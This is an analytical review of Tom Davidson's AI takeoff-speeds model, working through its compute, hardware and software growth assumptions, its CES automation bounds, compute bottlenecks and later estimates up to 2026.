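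His documents give different figures for how much slower. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a growth rate of 110% in one place, which is an OOM about every two years, and 75% in others. The summary says that the share grows "by ~3X per year (growth rate of 72%)", but tripling in a year is an instantaneous rate of ln 3, or 110%. An instantaneous rate of 72% only slightly more than doubles the share each year.

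The toy model must have used 72%, because its effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year while the share is rising and by about 0.4 once the share reaches its cap. The share therefore adds about 0.3 OOMs a year, which is close to the 0.31 that a 72% rate gives and well below the 0.48 that 110% would give. The "3X" may actually describe the dollars spent on the largest run, which grow at 94% (72% for the share plus 22% for chip production), or a factor of 2.6 a year.

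Room to raise the share matters most when the distance to AGI is short. If AGI were only 2 OOMs beyond the 20% system and there were 2 OOMs of room, one company could buy most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia, make its next training run 100 times larger and cross the distance at once. Davidson points out that developers could prevent such a jump by doing very large training runs early, while AI is still weak, so that no room is left later. But this could also make both wake-up and AGI come sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

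### How research spending becomes progress

For software and FLOP/$, Davidson uses the semi-endogenous growth model. In its simplest form the equation is

dS/dt = a × R × S^(1−β),

where S is the level of the technology, R is research effort per year and a is a constant. The larger β is, the faster further improvements get harder to find. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a longer version for software, which also includes the computation available for experiments and a penalty for having many researchers work in parallel.

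If S was negligible when research began, the solution is that S is proportional to (cumulative research)^(1/β), where cumulative research is all the research anyone has ever done on the technology. Writing r for 1/β gives

growth of S = r × growth of cumulative research.

Each time cumulative research doubles, the technology doubles r times. Each doubling of the technology takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, so improvements get harder to find whatever the value of r.

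**Hardware.** To estimate r for hardware, Davidson divides the growth of FLOP/$ by the growth of cumulative spending on semiconductor research, adjusted for inflation.

| Period | Growth of FLOP/$ | Growth of cumulative research | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| Whole period, 1970–2018 | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
| Graphics processors only, 2006–2022 | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

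Davidson sets r at 5.2, so each doubling of FLOP/$ takes about 14% more research than the last. This estimate describes the data but doesn't test the model, because dividing one growth rate by another gives a value of r for any two trends. The value also differs between periods. If r were constant, slower growth in research would explain all of the slowdown in FLOP/$ after 2008, but it explains only part. He allows for this by making r fall towards zero as chips approach physical limits.

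The evidence for software is much thinner. OpenAI found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, halved every 16 months, a growth rate of 52% in efficiency. To measure research effort, Davidson used Tamay Besiroglu's counts of authors in three fields of machine learning, adjusted for researchers' pay. By that measure, effort grew 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in work on graphs. Dividing 52% by the 20% for vision gives an r of about 2.5.

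Davidson then halves this to 1.25, following Bio Anchors, because image recognition gives researchers quick and clear feedback and nobody has trained AGI. People may also tend to measure progress in the fields where it is fastest. But some new algorithms save more in large training runs than in small ones, which would make progress towards AGI faster than the image data suggest. The true r could also be higher because the 20% is growth in yearly research. Cumulative research probably grew more slowly, which would mean dividing by a smaller number. Davidson estimates that AGI would arrive about three years sooner with an r of 2.5, and he uses a range of 0.8 to 5 in his Monte Carlo analysis.

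With an r of 1.25, each doubling of software takes 74% more research than the last, compared with 14% for hardware. Software can keep improving at a steady rate only if research on it grows quickly.

### Why faster spending takes years to show

Davidson guesses that spending on hardware research will grow 17% a year after wake-up, up from about 5%. American spending on defence research grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and spending on space research grew 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. More recently, research spending grew 17% a year at ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, and 19% a year at Nvidia. Many skilled people in finance and physics could also move into the field. The number of papers on covid-19 grew almost a hundredfold in the first half of 2020, which made Davidson more confident that researchers can switch fields quickly. He would still be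 surprised by growth above 35% a year, which would double the field in two years.

If cumulative spending grew at 17%, FLOP/$ would grow at 5.2 × 17%, or 88%, and double about every nine months. But raising the growth rate of yearly spending to 17% would take a long time to have this effect. If yearly spending has grown at 5% for many decades, the cumulative total is 20 times the latest year's spending. The total would therefore still grow at about 5% at first, and its growth would speed up only as the new, larger budgets came to outweigh the old ones.

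| Years after wake-up | Growth of cumulative spending | Growth of FLOP/$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 26% |
| 4 | 8% | 40% |
| 8 | 11% | 55% |
| 12 | 13% | 67% |
| 20 | 16% | 82% |

Over the first eight years, FLOP/$ grows at about 40% on average, less than half the eventual rate. Davidson says this forecast "feels a little slow". Yearly spending might double at once before growing steadily, which would immediately raise the growth rate of cumulative spending from 5% to 10%. But he isn't sure the field could use so much money well so suddenly.

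The result also depends on what counts as hardware research. Davidson counts the whole semiconductor industry, but most of its spending isn't aimed at AI. Spending on AI chip research alone was probably a few billion dollars a year, so its past total was smaller and easier to outgrow, and it had more room to expand. He thinks this narrower category matters more in the short run, when designers can adapt existing manufacturing methods to AI, and the wider one matters more in the long run, when progress needs new kinds of hardware. His model may therefore make hardware improve too slowly at first and too quickly later.

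He assumes that spending on software research grows 25% a year, so software improves by 1.25 × 25%, or 31%, a year and doubles every 2.2 years. The lag barely matters here because spending was already growing at about 20%. He chose a higher growth rate than for hardware because the software field was smaller and was already growing faster than 17%.

### Eight years for four orders of magnitude

These are the inputs to the toy model:

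| Input | Growth rate after wake-up |
|---|---|
| Share of chips in the largest run | 72% until the share has risen tenfold, then 0% |
| World chip production | 22% |
| FLOP/$ | 26% at first, about 40% on average over eight years |
| Software | 31% |

The growth rates of the four inputs at first add up to 151% a year, or about 0.7 OOMs a year. The share grows at 72% a year, so it takes 3.2 years to rise tenfold. After that, only the other three inputs grow, at a combined average rate of 93% a year, or 0.4 OOMs a year.

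The share can supply only 1 of the 4 OOMs, so chip production, FLOP/$ and software have to supply the other 3. Together they grow by 0.4 OOMs a year, so this takes 7.5 years, which Davidson rounds to 8. That is half of the 16 years implied by Bio Anchors' long-run trends, mainly because spending on the largest run grows much faster in his model. The full simulation includes delays that the toy model ignores, which lengthen takeoff to about 12 years without help from AI, compared with about 5 years with it.

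The confusion between 72% and "3X" doesn't affect the 8-year figure. If the share tripled every year, it would reach its cap after two years instead of three, but the other inputs would still need 7.5 years to contribute their 3 OOMs. The growth rate matters more if the share has plenty of room to grow. With 3 OOMs of room, takeoff would last 5.7 years if the share grew 72% a year and 4.7 years if it tripled every year.

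The amount of room and the distance both have a larger effect than the pace. If the distance were halved, putting AGI only 2 OOMs beyond the 20% system, a 1-OOM rise in the share would cover half of it, and takeoff would last two to three years, less than half the original time.

### What has happened since 2023

Training runs have grown much faster than Davidson expected. *Takeoff speeds update*, a post on LessWrong, uses newer figures from Epoch AI to estimate that effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original interactive model. In 2025 Davidson and Houlden estimated about tenfold. The two newer estimates equal about 1.1 and 1.0 OOMs a year, faster than even the 0.7 the toy model predicts for the years just after wake-up.

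According to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, the physical computation used in training was growing about fourfold a year. In the toy model it grows a little over threefold a year just after wake-up, so Davidson was nearly right about the pace but expected it to come later than it did.

The fourfold figure combines growth in spending and hardware efficiency, so it can't show whether he was right about either one. If FLOP/$ kept growing at the 28% a year he measured for graphics processors, spending on the largest runs was tripling every year, faster than the 2.6-fold growth he expected after wake-up. That spending growth still wouldn't show how fast chip production was growing, because a developer can enlarge its runs by taking a bigger share of the same chips. Total revenue from AI chips wouldn't show it either, since rising prices increase revenue without adding computation.

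**Software.** This is where Davidson's forecast was furthest off. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency had been doubling every 2.5 years and would double every 2.2 years after wake-up. Davidson and Houlden cite estimates from Epoch AI that it doubles every nine months in computer vision, and that improvements in the main phase of training add an OOM about every two years, which is a doubling every seven months. (They also assume that software doubles every three months, but they define software more broadly there. A change that makes AI as useful to research as running twice as many copies counts as a doubling, so this figure isn't comparable with the 2.5 years.)

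Davidson's estimate of r has held up better. Davidson and Houlden report that Epoch AI's figure for computer vision is about 1.4, close to the 1.25 that Davidson reached by halving a much rougher estimate. If r is 1.4 and efficiency doubles every nine months, cumulative research must have been growing at about 66% a year. His main error would then be his estimate that research effort was growing at 20%.

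This makes it risky to extrapolate the recent pace in a model that leaves out AI's help. At 66%, cumulative research grows 14-fold every four years, which human researchers alone would struggle to sustain for long.

The measurements may also still need to be discounted. Davidson knew in 2023 that efficiency on image recognition was doubling every 16 months, but he deliberately assumed slower progress towards AGI. Faster progress on benchmarks doesn't show that this discount was wrong. If algorithms improve threefold a year on what researchers can measure, the same discount would give software growth of 55% instead of 110%.

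Faster growth before takeoff also leaves less room to raise the share later. If FLOP/$ grew at 28% and chip production at 22%, the share would have to grow at 89% for training runs to grow fourfold. Eight years of this would use up about 3 OOMs of room, whereas Davidson expected to lose about 2 by 2030. Little or no room might then remain when takeoff starts, unless chip production also grew faster than he assumed.

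The table shows how long takeoff lasts in the toy model under these different assumptions. The distance is 4 OOMs throughout, and chip production and hardware research grow as Davidson assumed.

| Software growth | Share can still rise tenfold | Share already at its cap |
|---|---|---|
| 31%, Davidson's assumption | 7.5 years | 9.6 years |
| 55%, half the measured rate | 6.1 years | 7.9 years |
| 110%, the measured rate | 4.2 years | 5.5 years |

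If software keeps improving at the measured rate and all of that progress carries over to AGI, takeoff takes about half as long as Davidson calculated, or somewhat more than half as long if the share has already reached its cap. If only half of the progress carries over and the share has reached its cap, the two changes almost cancel out and takeoff again takes about eight years.

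## How partial automation speeds up research and output

All these durations leave out the work that AI itself could do once it reaches the 20% mark. To include it, Davidson adapted the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) task model from the economics of automation. This model estimates how much more gets done when machines take over some tasks and people keep the rest. The simulation uses it for the world's output of goods and services, for hardware research and for software research, as described in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*.

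### An economy of equal tasks

Davidson introduces the rule with a simplified economy that has no machinery and in which people do nearly all the work. Suppose this economy consists of 100 equally important tasks, and call the labour that goes into each one at the start 1 unit. In the CES model,

output = [average of (input to each task)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Davidson's best guess for the substitution parameter, ρ (rho), is −0.5. If every input is 1, output is 1, and doubling every input doubles output. Uneven inputs produce less than even inputs with the same average. If half the tasks get 1 unit and the other half get 4, the average input is 2.5 but output is only about 1.8, because a surplus of one kind of work only partly makes up for a shortage of another.

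Now let AI take over a share x of the tasks. The people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets 1/(1 − x) units of labour. AI must at least match this on its own tasks, since otherwise the tasks wouldn't count as automated. Every task therefore gets at least 1/(1 − x) units, and output rises to at least

1/(1 − x).

AI may supply far more than that. Because ρ is negative, a very large input raised to the power ρ is close to zero. With ρ at −0.5, for example, an input of 10,000 becomes 0.01. If the supply of AI is unlimited, the automated tasks contribute nothing to the sum and only the human tasks are left:

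output = [(1 − x) × (1/(1 − x))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ).

With ρ at −0.5 the exponent is 3, so the upper bound is the cube of the lower one.

| Share of tasks automated | Output rises at least | Output rises at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 1.95-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 64-fold |

When AI does half the tasks, output doubles because people concentrate on the other half, and abundant AI can multiply it by up to 4 again. With ten times as much AI as it takes to match the people, output is 4.6 times its original level, and with a hundred times as much, it is 6.6 times that level. Davidson expects AI to be abundant, at least in research. The *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that soon after wake-up, about 10% of the world's computation goes to running AI on software research (20% in the summary). It also assumes that an AGI would be about 60 times as productive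 as a human researcher, because it could think faster, never rest and run many copies of its best version.

The lower bound depends on people changing tasks immediately, which is more realistic in research than elsewhere. If AI writes a programmer's code, they can spend the afternoon planning the next experiment. But a lorry driver whose whole job is automated may take years to find other work, and output rises by less in the meantime.

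For research, "output" means the amount of research done in a year. Doubling it doubles the pace of progress only at first, because each further improvement is harder to find. Suppose software research has been growing at 25% a year, which improves software by 31% a year. If AI suddenly took over half the tasks and doubled the research done each year, software would improve at 62% a year. If nothing further were automated, this rate would fall to 38% after four years and continue towards 31%. For progress to stay faster, AI must keep taking over more tasks or keep doing more work on the tasks it already has.

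### What rho measures

Economists usually describe how far buyers shift towards something when it becomes cheaper with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). At Davidson's ρ of −0.5, σ is two-thirds. If the price of one task falls 1,000-fold relative to another, people use 100 times as much of it relative to the other (1,000^(2/3) = 100), and relative spending on it falls to a tenth of what it was.

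Whenever σ is below 1, automated tasks lose weight in this way, and the tasks that people still do come to account for most spending. Economists call this a Baumol effect. The *Takeoff speeds report* compares it to agriculture's long decline as a share of GDP while education and health care grew. Because of this shift, a model with a fixed list of tasks can also represent the appearance of new tasks, provided they are new uses of abilities that AI doesn't yet have.

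The upper bound is very sensitive to σ. It can also be written as 1/(1 − x)^(1/(1 − σ)), which rises steeply as σ approaches 1.

| ρ | Elasticity σ | Most that output can rise if AI does half the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 4-fold |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 8-fold |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 11-fold |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 64-fold |
| 0 | 1 | No limit |

Raising the elasticity from 0.67 to 0.83 makes the maximum eight times larger, and economists would struggle to tell those two values apart in most data. Davidson describes his own evidence on the strength of these bottlenecks as only "weakly-relevant". The lower bound doesn't depend on ρ, so the uncertainty matters little when AI does 20% of tasks, where the two bounds are close together, but a great deal when it does 75%.

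### Why a Cobb-Douglas function would give a faster takeoff

A ρ of zero turns the CES model into a Cobb-Douglas function, the standard textbook formula for production. Inputs then multiply. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks in software research, the research done in a year is

research = (human labour)^(1 − f) × (effective compute running AI)^f,

up to a constant. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses this version to explain automation because the growth rates are easy to work out by hand, although the simulation itself uses the CES version.

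The two versions agree when AI only just matches the people it replaces. They diverge as AI becomes more plentiful, as these figures for an economy with half its tasks automated show:

| AI supplied, as a multiple of what it takes to match people | Output, CES with ρ = −0.5 | Output, Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 63 |

In the Cobb-Douglas column, every tenfold increase in AI multiplies output by 3.2. In the CES column, the gain shrinks each time because the tasks left to people limit total output. Doubling AI from 100 to 200 times the matching level adds less than 6% to output. AI can then speed up research further mainly by automating more tasks, which takes larger training runs or better algorithms. With Cobb-Douglas, running more copies of existing systems would be enough to keep research accelerating, so takeoff would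 be faster.

The simpler formula gives a rough idea of when AI's contribution starts to matter. If effective compute grows at an instantaneous rate of 100% a year, doubling a little faster than once a year, AI contributes f × 100% to the growth of software research, where f is the fraction of tasks AI does. This exceeds the 25% growth that Davidson expects from human investment once AI does more than a quarter of the tasks.

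In hardware research, equipment accounts for 30% of the work, so AI contributes 0.7 × f × 100%, where f is the share of tasks it does. This overtakes the expected 17% growth in human effort when AI does about 24% of the tasks. Spending on chips takes longer to respond because it rises with GDP, and the *Takeoff speeds report* attributes half of GDP to physical capital. AI therefore contributes 0.5 × f × 100%, which doesn't overtake the 22% from human investment until AI does about 45% of the tasks.

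Bottlenecks raise all of these thresholds. For software research, about 35% may be more realistic than 25%, according to a footnote. Even so, AI would become the main source of growth in research fairly early in takeoff, well before it could do most of the work.

### Tasks that only capital can do

People and AI both need equipment. In the full simulation, a fixed share of tasks belongs to physical capital, and neither people nor AI can do them. Even unlimited AGI therefore raises output only so far if the stock of machines stays the same. If capital does a share α of the tasks, the ceiling is

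1/α^(−1/ρ).

The exponent is smaller by 1 than in the earlier formula because machines, unlike people, can't move to other tasks when AI automates some of them.

Davidson puts this ceiling at about 6-fold for GDP and about 100-fold for hardware research. He calls this a "wild guess". If capital does half the tasks in the economy, the 6-fold ceiling implies a ρ of about −0.4, while the 4-fold ceiling in his longer text implies −0.5. If capital does 30% of hardware research, the 100-fold ceiling implies a ρ of about −0.26. With the economy's ρ of −0.4, the ceiling for hardware research would be only 20-fold. Most of the difference between the two ceilings therefore comes from assuming that thinking can replace equipment more easily in research than in production.

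Davidson based that assumption on intuition. He imagined billions of copies of the best human minds running at a hundred times human speed. He thought they could speed up research enormously, but couldn't increase the supply of goods and services nearly as much unless technology also improved.

The evidence for capital's share of the work is better than the evidence for ρ. For hardware research, the *Takeoff speeds report* cites spending data in which labour receives 65% of the total, or as much as 90% if some ambiguous categories count as labour. These data cover research in general, so they may not fit chipmaking, where machines are very expensive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes a labour share of about 70% from US National Science Foundation figures, which supports the same 30% for everything else. It adds that AI might be able to do some of the work that budgets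 now count as non-labour spending. However, budget shares reflect how important each input is now, while a ceiling depends on what happens after one input has grown thousands of times larger than the other.

Labour receives about 65% of GDP in rich countries and about half worldwide. Davidson assigns half to cognitive work alone. He accepts that this is too high for the world economy, since some of labour's share pays for physical work, but he thinks it reasonable for the semiconductor industry, which matters most to the model. The simulation has no separate category for manual work. It treats every task as either cognitive work, which AI can eventually do, or part of capital.

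If ρ is −0.5 throughout and capital does half of all tasks, automating half of the cognitive tasks multiplies GDP by 1.4 to 2.2. Without capital, the range was 2 to 8. GDP therefore responds much less to AI than research does.

The ceiling rises as the economy builds more machines, but building them takes time. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, models the American economy sector by sector after full automation. Each sector can grow only as fast as its existing capacity and the demands of other growing sectors allow. The industries that make capital goods are a small part of the economy today, so they have to expand before much else can. Even if the economy reinvests everything beyond current consumption, energy production can't double within the first two years. If that's right, the limit on physical capital would last for years, which is as long as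 Davidson's median takeoff.

Two of Davidson's simplifications make takeoff slower in his model. First, each extra percentage point of GDP growth adds only one point to growth in chip spending, so if AI lifts GDP growth from 3% to 5%, chip spending grows at 24% instead of 22%. In practice, investors would probably put a disproportionate share of the extra capacity into chip factories. Second, the model leaves out AI's help with research outside hardware and software. Including it would make takeoff faster, but Davidson is unsure by how much, because research takes years to raise GDP, whereas doubling the inputs to production raises it immediately.

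### Computation for experiments

Software research needs little equipment apart from computers. Researchers rarely know in advance whether a new training method will work, so they test it on a model. The simulation therefore uses the physical computation available for experiments in place of capital.

The *Takeoff speeds report* includes a calculation without this limit. It supposes that training AGI takes only 1e32 effective FLOP and that a tenth of the training computation then runs AGIs on software research, which is enough for 100 million of them. Doubling the level of software might by then take 4 million researcher-years, 100 times the report's estimate for today, and the AGIs would do it in a few weeks. But 100 million researchers would have far more ideas than they could test on the computers available, so progress might depend more on how quickly they could run experiments than on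 the number of researchers.

Davidson returned to this problem in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note he describes as rough, which responds to an objection from Epoch AI. Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing was about 0.7 (a ρ of −0.4). If AI research has a similar elasticity, and computation and thinking start with equal weight, then without more computation, software can improve at most about 6 times as fast as today, however many AI researchers are added.

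Applying the note's formula to different amounts of cognitive labour shows how much depends on ρ:

| Increase in cognitive labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100-fold | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000-fold | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

The figures are multiples of the current pace of software progress, with computation held fixed and no allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. Forethought reports that economists' estimates of ρ in other fields range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum between 2 and 100 times the current pace. Davidson argues that the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. He says the choice within this range makes little difference in the early stages, but by the time cognitive labour has grown 1,000-fold, the pace of progress already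 differs by a factor of three between the two ends of the range.

Davidson's most direct reason is that a maximum below 10 times the current pace seems implausible to him. With unlimited thinking, researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, learn more from small models and optimise every piece of code. He formed this view partly by talking to AI researchers, and nobody has measured the maximum. He thinks a sceptic could reasonably accept a low one.

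Another reason is that studies of factories measure what happens when a firm adds workers, whereas AI researchers might also become cleverer and faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone in the field were as good as its best people instead of its median ones. The median answer was six times faster. This is a guess from a very small group, but if it's even roughly right, data on the number of workers would miss an important effect of researcher quality.

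Bottlenecks also tend to appear weaker in estimates over longer periods than in estimates over a year or so. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms eventually invent production methods suited to whatever they have in abundance. This takes years in factories, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

He also questions whether computation is the right thing to hold fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. The Full Takeoff Model excludes this effect because it counts only physical computation for experiments, so on this argument it overstates the bottleneck. The usual reply is that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and better algorithms don't increase the number of those. But training runs have grown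 much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so developers could run fewer of these experiments over the past decade, yet algorithms have continued to improve. This is probably the strongest evidence in the note, because it concerns AI research itself.

### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu made a first estimate of σ for leading AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on staff, pay and computation at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers during this period. If companies respond to such a change by using much more computation per researcher, the two are good substitutes, but if they keep the ratio nearly the same, neither can easily replace the other.

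The answer depended on how they measured computation. When they counted it the ordinary way, σ was about 2.6 (ρ of about 0.6), which means researchers could replace computation so easily that there would be no ceiling. When they instead counted experiments near the size of the largest training runs, σ was about zero. More researchers would then achieve nothing without more experiments, and the bottleneck would be far tighter than in Davidson's model.

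Whitfill and Wu lean moderately towards the version with large experiments, but it relies on weak data about research computation, which companies rarely publish. They took the ratio of research to training computation from a report about OpenAI in 2024 and applied it to every company and year. This practically assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two quantities whose relationship they wanted to measure. An elasticity of zero is also hard to reconcile with a decade in which large experiments became scarcer and algorithms kept improving. Their results don't give a usable value of ρ, so a figure between −0.2 and 0 is still a judgement.

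Even a good estimate from past data might not apply to a world with AGI. The CES formula keeps σ the same however uneven the inputs become, and nobody has tested this over a 1,000-fold change. Davidson cites this as a reason to give less weight to the low estimates from manufacturing. *Comment on Barnett 2025* shows that an estimate from past data can also be too high. It responds to an estimate, based on data from the covid-19 pandemic, of how well remote work substitutes for other work. If tasks differ even slightly more than the simple formula allows, an elasticity that starts high can fall very quickly as remote labour multiplies. The jobs that went remote in the pandemic were also not a random selection, so the data may exaggerate how easily other jobs could go remote.

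### Work on bottlenecks in 2026

Later models separate uses of computation that the Full Takeoff Model treats more simply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, distinguishes computation for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new systems. A shortage of any of the three could weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research, as could a shortage of human labour if AI can help with only some parts of the process. Better algorithms might let a laboratory run more AI researchers than its computation for experiments can support, or those researchers might find improvements faster than the laboratory can train new models that use them.

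*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) keeps a CES model of research tasks with σ between 0 and 1, but separates two effects of better AI technology. It can make AI more efficient, so that the same computation does more research, or more capable, so that fewer tasks are left that only people can do. If a 1% improvement in technology reduces the share of these human-only tasks by μ%, Davidson's upper bound rises by about μ/(1 − σ)%, or 3μ% with his σ of two-thirds. Once AI is plentiful, greater efficiency adds almost nothing, since the upper bound already assumes unlimited AI, but reducing the human-only share from 50% to 25% raises the bound from 8-fold to 64-fold.

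As long as people still do some of the research, the rate at which AI learns new tasks matters more than the number of AI copies. The 2026 model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it can show when AI could replace human thinking but not whether laboratories would have enough computers to test the results.

### Whether AI research is easier to automate than other work

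Davidson assumes that AI needs somewhat less training to automate hardware and software research than to automate the economy as a whole. For example, AI that can readily automate 20% of tasks in the economy might already have automated 40% of research tasks. In the CES model without capital, automating 40% of research tasks instead of 20% raises the research speed-up from 1.25–1.95 times to 1.7–4.6 times. If each tenfold increase in training computation automates the same additional share of tasks, a lead of 20 percentage points means research tasks need about a tenth as much training computation as other tasks.

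The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests that research has a lead in automation partly because it faces lower social and regulatory barriers than providing goods and services. A laboratory can give an AI system access to its code without a licensing board's approval, but a hospital would need approval to let one treat patients. AI companies also have the strongest reason to reorganise their work around AI, and their staff best understand what it can do. Because the definition of "readily" allows only a year for such changes, a sector that can reorganise faster has a higher automated share even if its tasks are equally hard.

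The lead is hard to check against the usual statistics from companies and surveys. A laboratory can count how much of its code AI writes, but research also includes choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting results. Suppose AI writes 90% of the code and coding takes 30% of researchers' paid time. AI then does 27% of the work, which by the lower bound makes research about 1.4 times as fast. Even 27% may be too high if people spend longer checking code than they used to spend writing it.

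Surveys of how many firms use AI count a company in which one department drafts letters with AI the same as one that has rebuilt its whole operation around it. Like revenue, they also reflect what firms have done with AI, not what they could do. High use in AI laboratories and low use elsewhere could therefore mean that research tasks are easier for AI, as Davidson assumes, or only that laboratories adopt their own products first. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing the same AI systems on tasks from both settings.

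## How the parts run together as one simulation

The CES model calculates how much research gets done when AI does a given share of the tasks. More research leads to larger training runs, which raise the share of tasks that AI can do, so each quantity depends on the other. Davidson knew of no simple formula for the result, so the Full Takeoff Model calculates it one time step at a time, starting each step from the results of the last.

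### What the simulation calculates and what it takes as given

The three CES production functions, for world output, hardware research and software research, each have five inputs, according to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*:

- capital (K), meaning machines and equipment
- labour (L)
- effective compute that runs AI (C)
- the level of automation, meaning which tasks AI does
- total factor productivity, meaning how much output comes from a given amount of the other inputs.

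The output of these functions determines how much capital, compute and automation there will be in the next step. Davidson sets the paths of labour and general productivity in advance, and without AI they make world output grow about 3% a year. He also sets how quickly people increase their spending on research, chips and training runs, and this pace changes only once, at wake-up. Faster AI progress can bring wake-up forward, but after that, human investment follows the preset schedule however well AI is doing, except that faster economic growth raises it slightly.

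### One step of the simulation

Take a year in which the world's chips could perform 1e31 operations, one training run uses 10% of this, and software is 100 times as efficient as in 2020. (These are round numbers for illustration.) The simulation first calculates the size of the largest training run:

largest run = world's computation × share in the run × software = 1e31 × 0.1 × 100 = 1e32 effective FLOP.

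The simulation then calculates which tasks AI can do. Under Davidson's best guesses, 1e32 training FLOP is enough for 20% of them. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that running AI takes 1e15 FLOP a second for the easiest 20% of tasks and 1e17 for AGI (1e16 in the summary). Running requirements vary less than training requirements because a model that takes 10 times as much computation to run typically takes about 100 times as much to train, and because training on longer tasks increases only the training computation.

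The simulation automates a task once there is enough AI to replace everyone doing it and make it worthwhile for them to switch to other work. The chips in this example could run about 30 billion copies of the 1e15 system, so there is enough AI, as there usually is in Davidson's runs. The simulation starts with 1.6 million people in software research and 16 million in hardware research. Davidson thinks these numbers are 10 to 100 times too high, but he kept them because they hardly affect the results.

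Next come the three production functions. In the simplified Cobb-Douglas form, with f as the share of cognitive tasks that AI does, they are

world output = K^0.5 × L^(0.5(1−f)) × C^(0.5f)

hardware research = K^0.3 × L^(0.7(1−f)) × C^(0.7f)

software research = L^(1−f) × C^f.

K, L and C are the amounts assigned to each activity. When f is 0, people do all the cognitive work, and when f is 1, labour drops out of the equation. The simulation itself uses the CES versions and adds computation for experiments as an input to software research. Human investment and automation multiply each other's effects. If investors double the people and equipment in hardware research, and automation doubles what they achieve, four times as much research gets done.

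The new research improves chips and software according to the semi-endogenous growth model. Some of the world's output goes into new capital, and some buys chips:

world's computation next year = world's computation this year + world output × share spent on chips × FLOP per dollar.

Finally, the simulation divides the new stocks of capital, labour and effective compute among the three activities, spreading people evenly over the tasks that AI can't yet do. Then the next step begins. Suppose that better software, better chips and more chips together triple effective compute during the year. The largest training run is now 3e32, and AI can do almost 30% of tasks if the share rises evenly with each order of magnitude.

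Growth in effective compute contributes to further growth in two ways. Larger training runs let AI do more kinds of tasks, and the additional compute lets more copies of AI work on each task.

### Wake-up and the limits on spending

The 6% of tasks that triggers wake-up is worth about $3 trillion a year by Davidson's conversion. Until wake-up, the people and equipment in hardware research grow about 4% a year and the people in software research 20%. The largest run takes a rising share of the world's chips until 2030, after which its share stays constant. At wake-up, growth in software research rises to 25%, and the other schedules change as follows:

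| Investment | Growth after wake-up | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| People and equipment in hardware research | 17% | 1% of world output |
| World spending on computation | 22% | 10% of world output |
| Largest run's share of computation | About 72% | 10% of a year's total |
| Share of computation running AI on software research | Rapid | 10% (20% in the summary) |

A single threshold is easy to simulate, but it makes every growth rate change abruptly and at the same time. Real investors would react at different times, some well before 6%.

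Davidson derives the limit on computation from the share of GDP that goes to wages, roughly 60%. If AI did the work of human brains, the world might spend a similar share of its income on chips. Davidson lowers this to 10% because running AI has other costs and because AI's work might be worth less than people are paid now. One training run can use a tenth of the computation, so it can cost up to about 1% of world output, or $1 trillion today. Bio Anchors caps this cost at about a quarter of that amount.

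The *Takeoff speeds report* limits spending on hardware research to 3% of world output, while the summary limits it to 1%. Davidson estimates that chip revenue is about six times research spending and supposes it could reach $30 trillion a year, which would support $5 trillion of research. He then halves this because all the world's research currently costs only about $2 trillion. The $30 trillion seems to be left over from a version in which spending on computation could reach 30% of world output. With the 10% limit, the same steps give about $0.8 trillion, which is close to the summary's 1% of world output.

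At 17% growth, hardware research takes about 15 years to reach the lower limit and about 20 to reach the higher one, so the discrepancy makes little difference to a takeoff that lasts five years. The limits matter more if AGI is very hard to train. Spending can then reach its ceiling before AGI arrives, and from that point it grows only as fast as the economy.

### Delays between research and results

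A field that doubles its staff doesn't usually make twice as much progress in a year, because some people duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. The simulation includes a penalty for this, which economists call "stepping on toes":

effective research = (research effort)^λ.

Davidson's best guess for λ (lambda) is about two-thirds, so doubling the effort gives 1.6 times as much effective research, and a tenfold increase gives 4.6 times as much.

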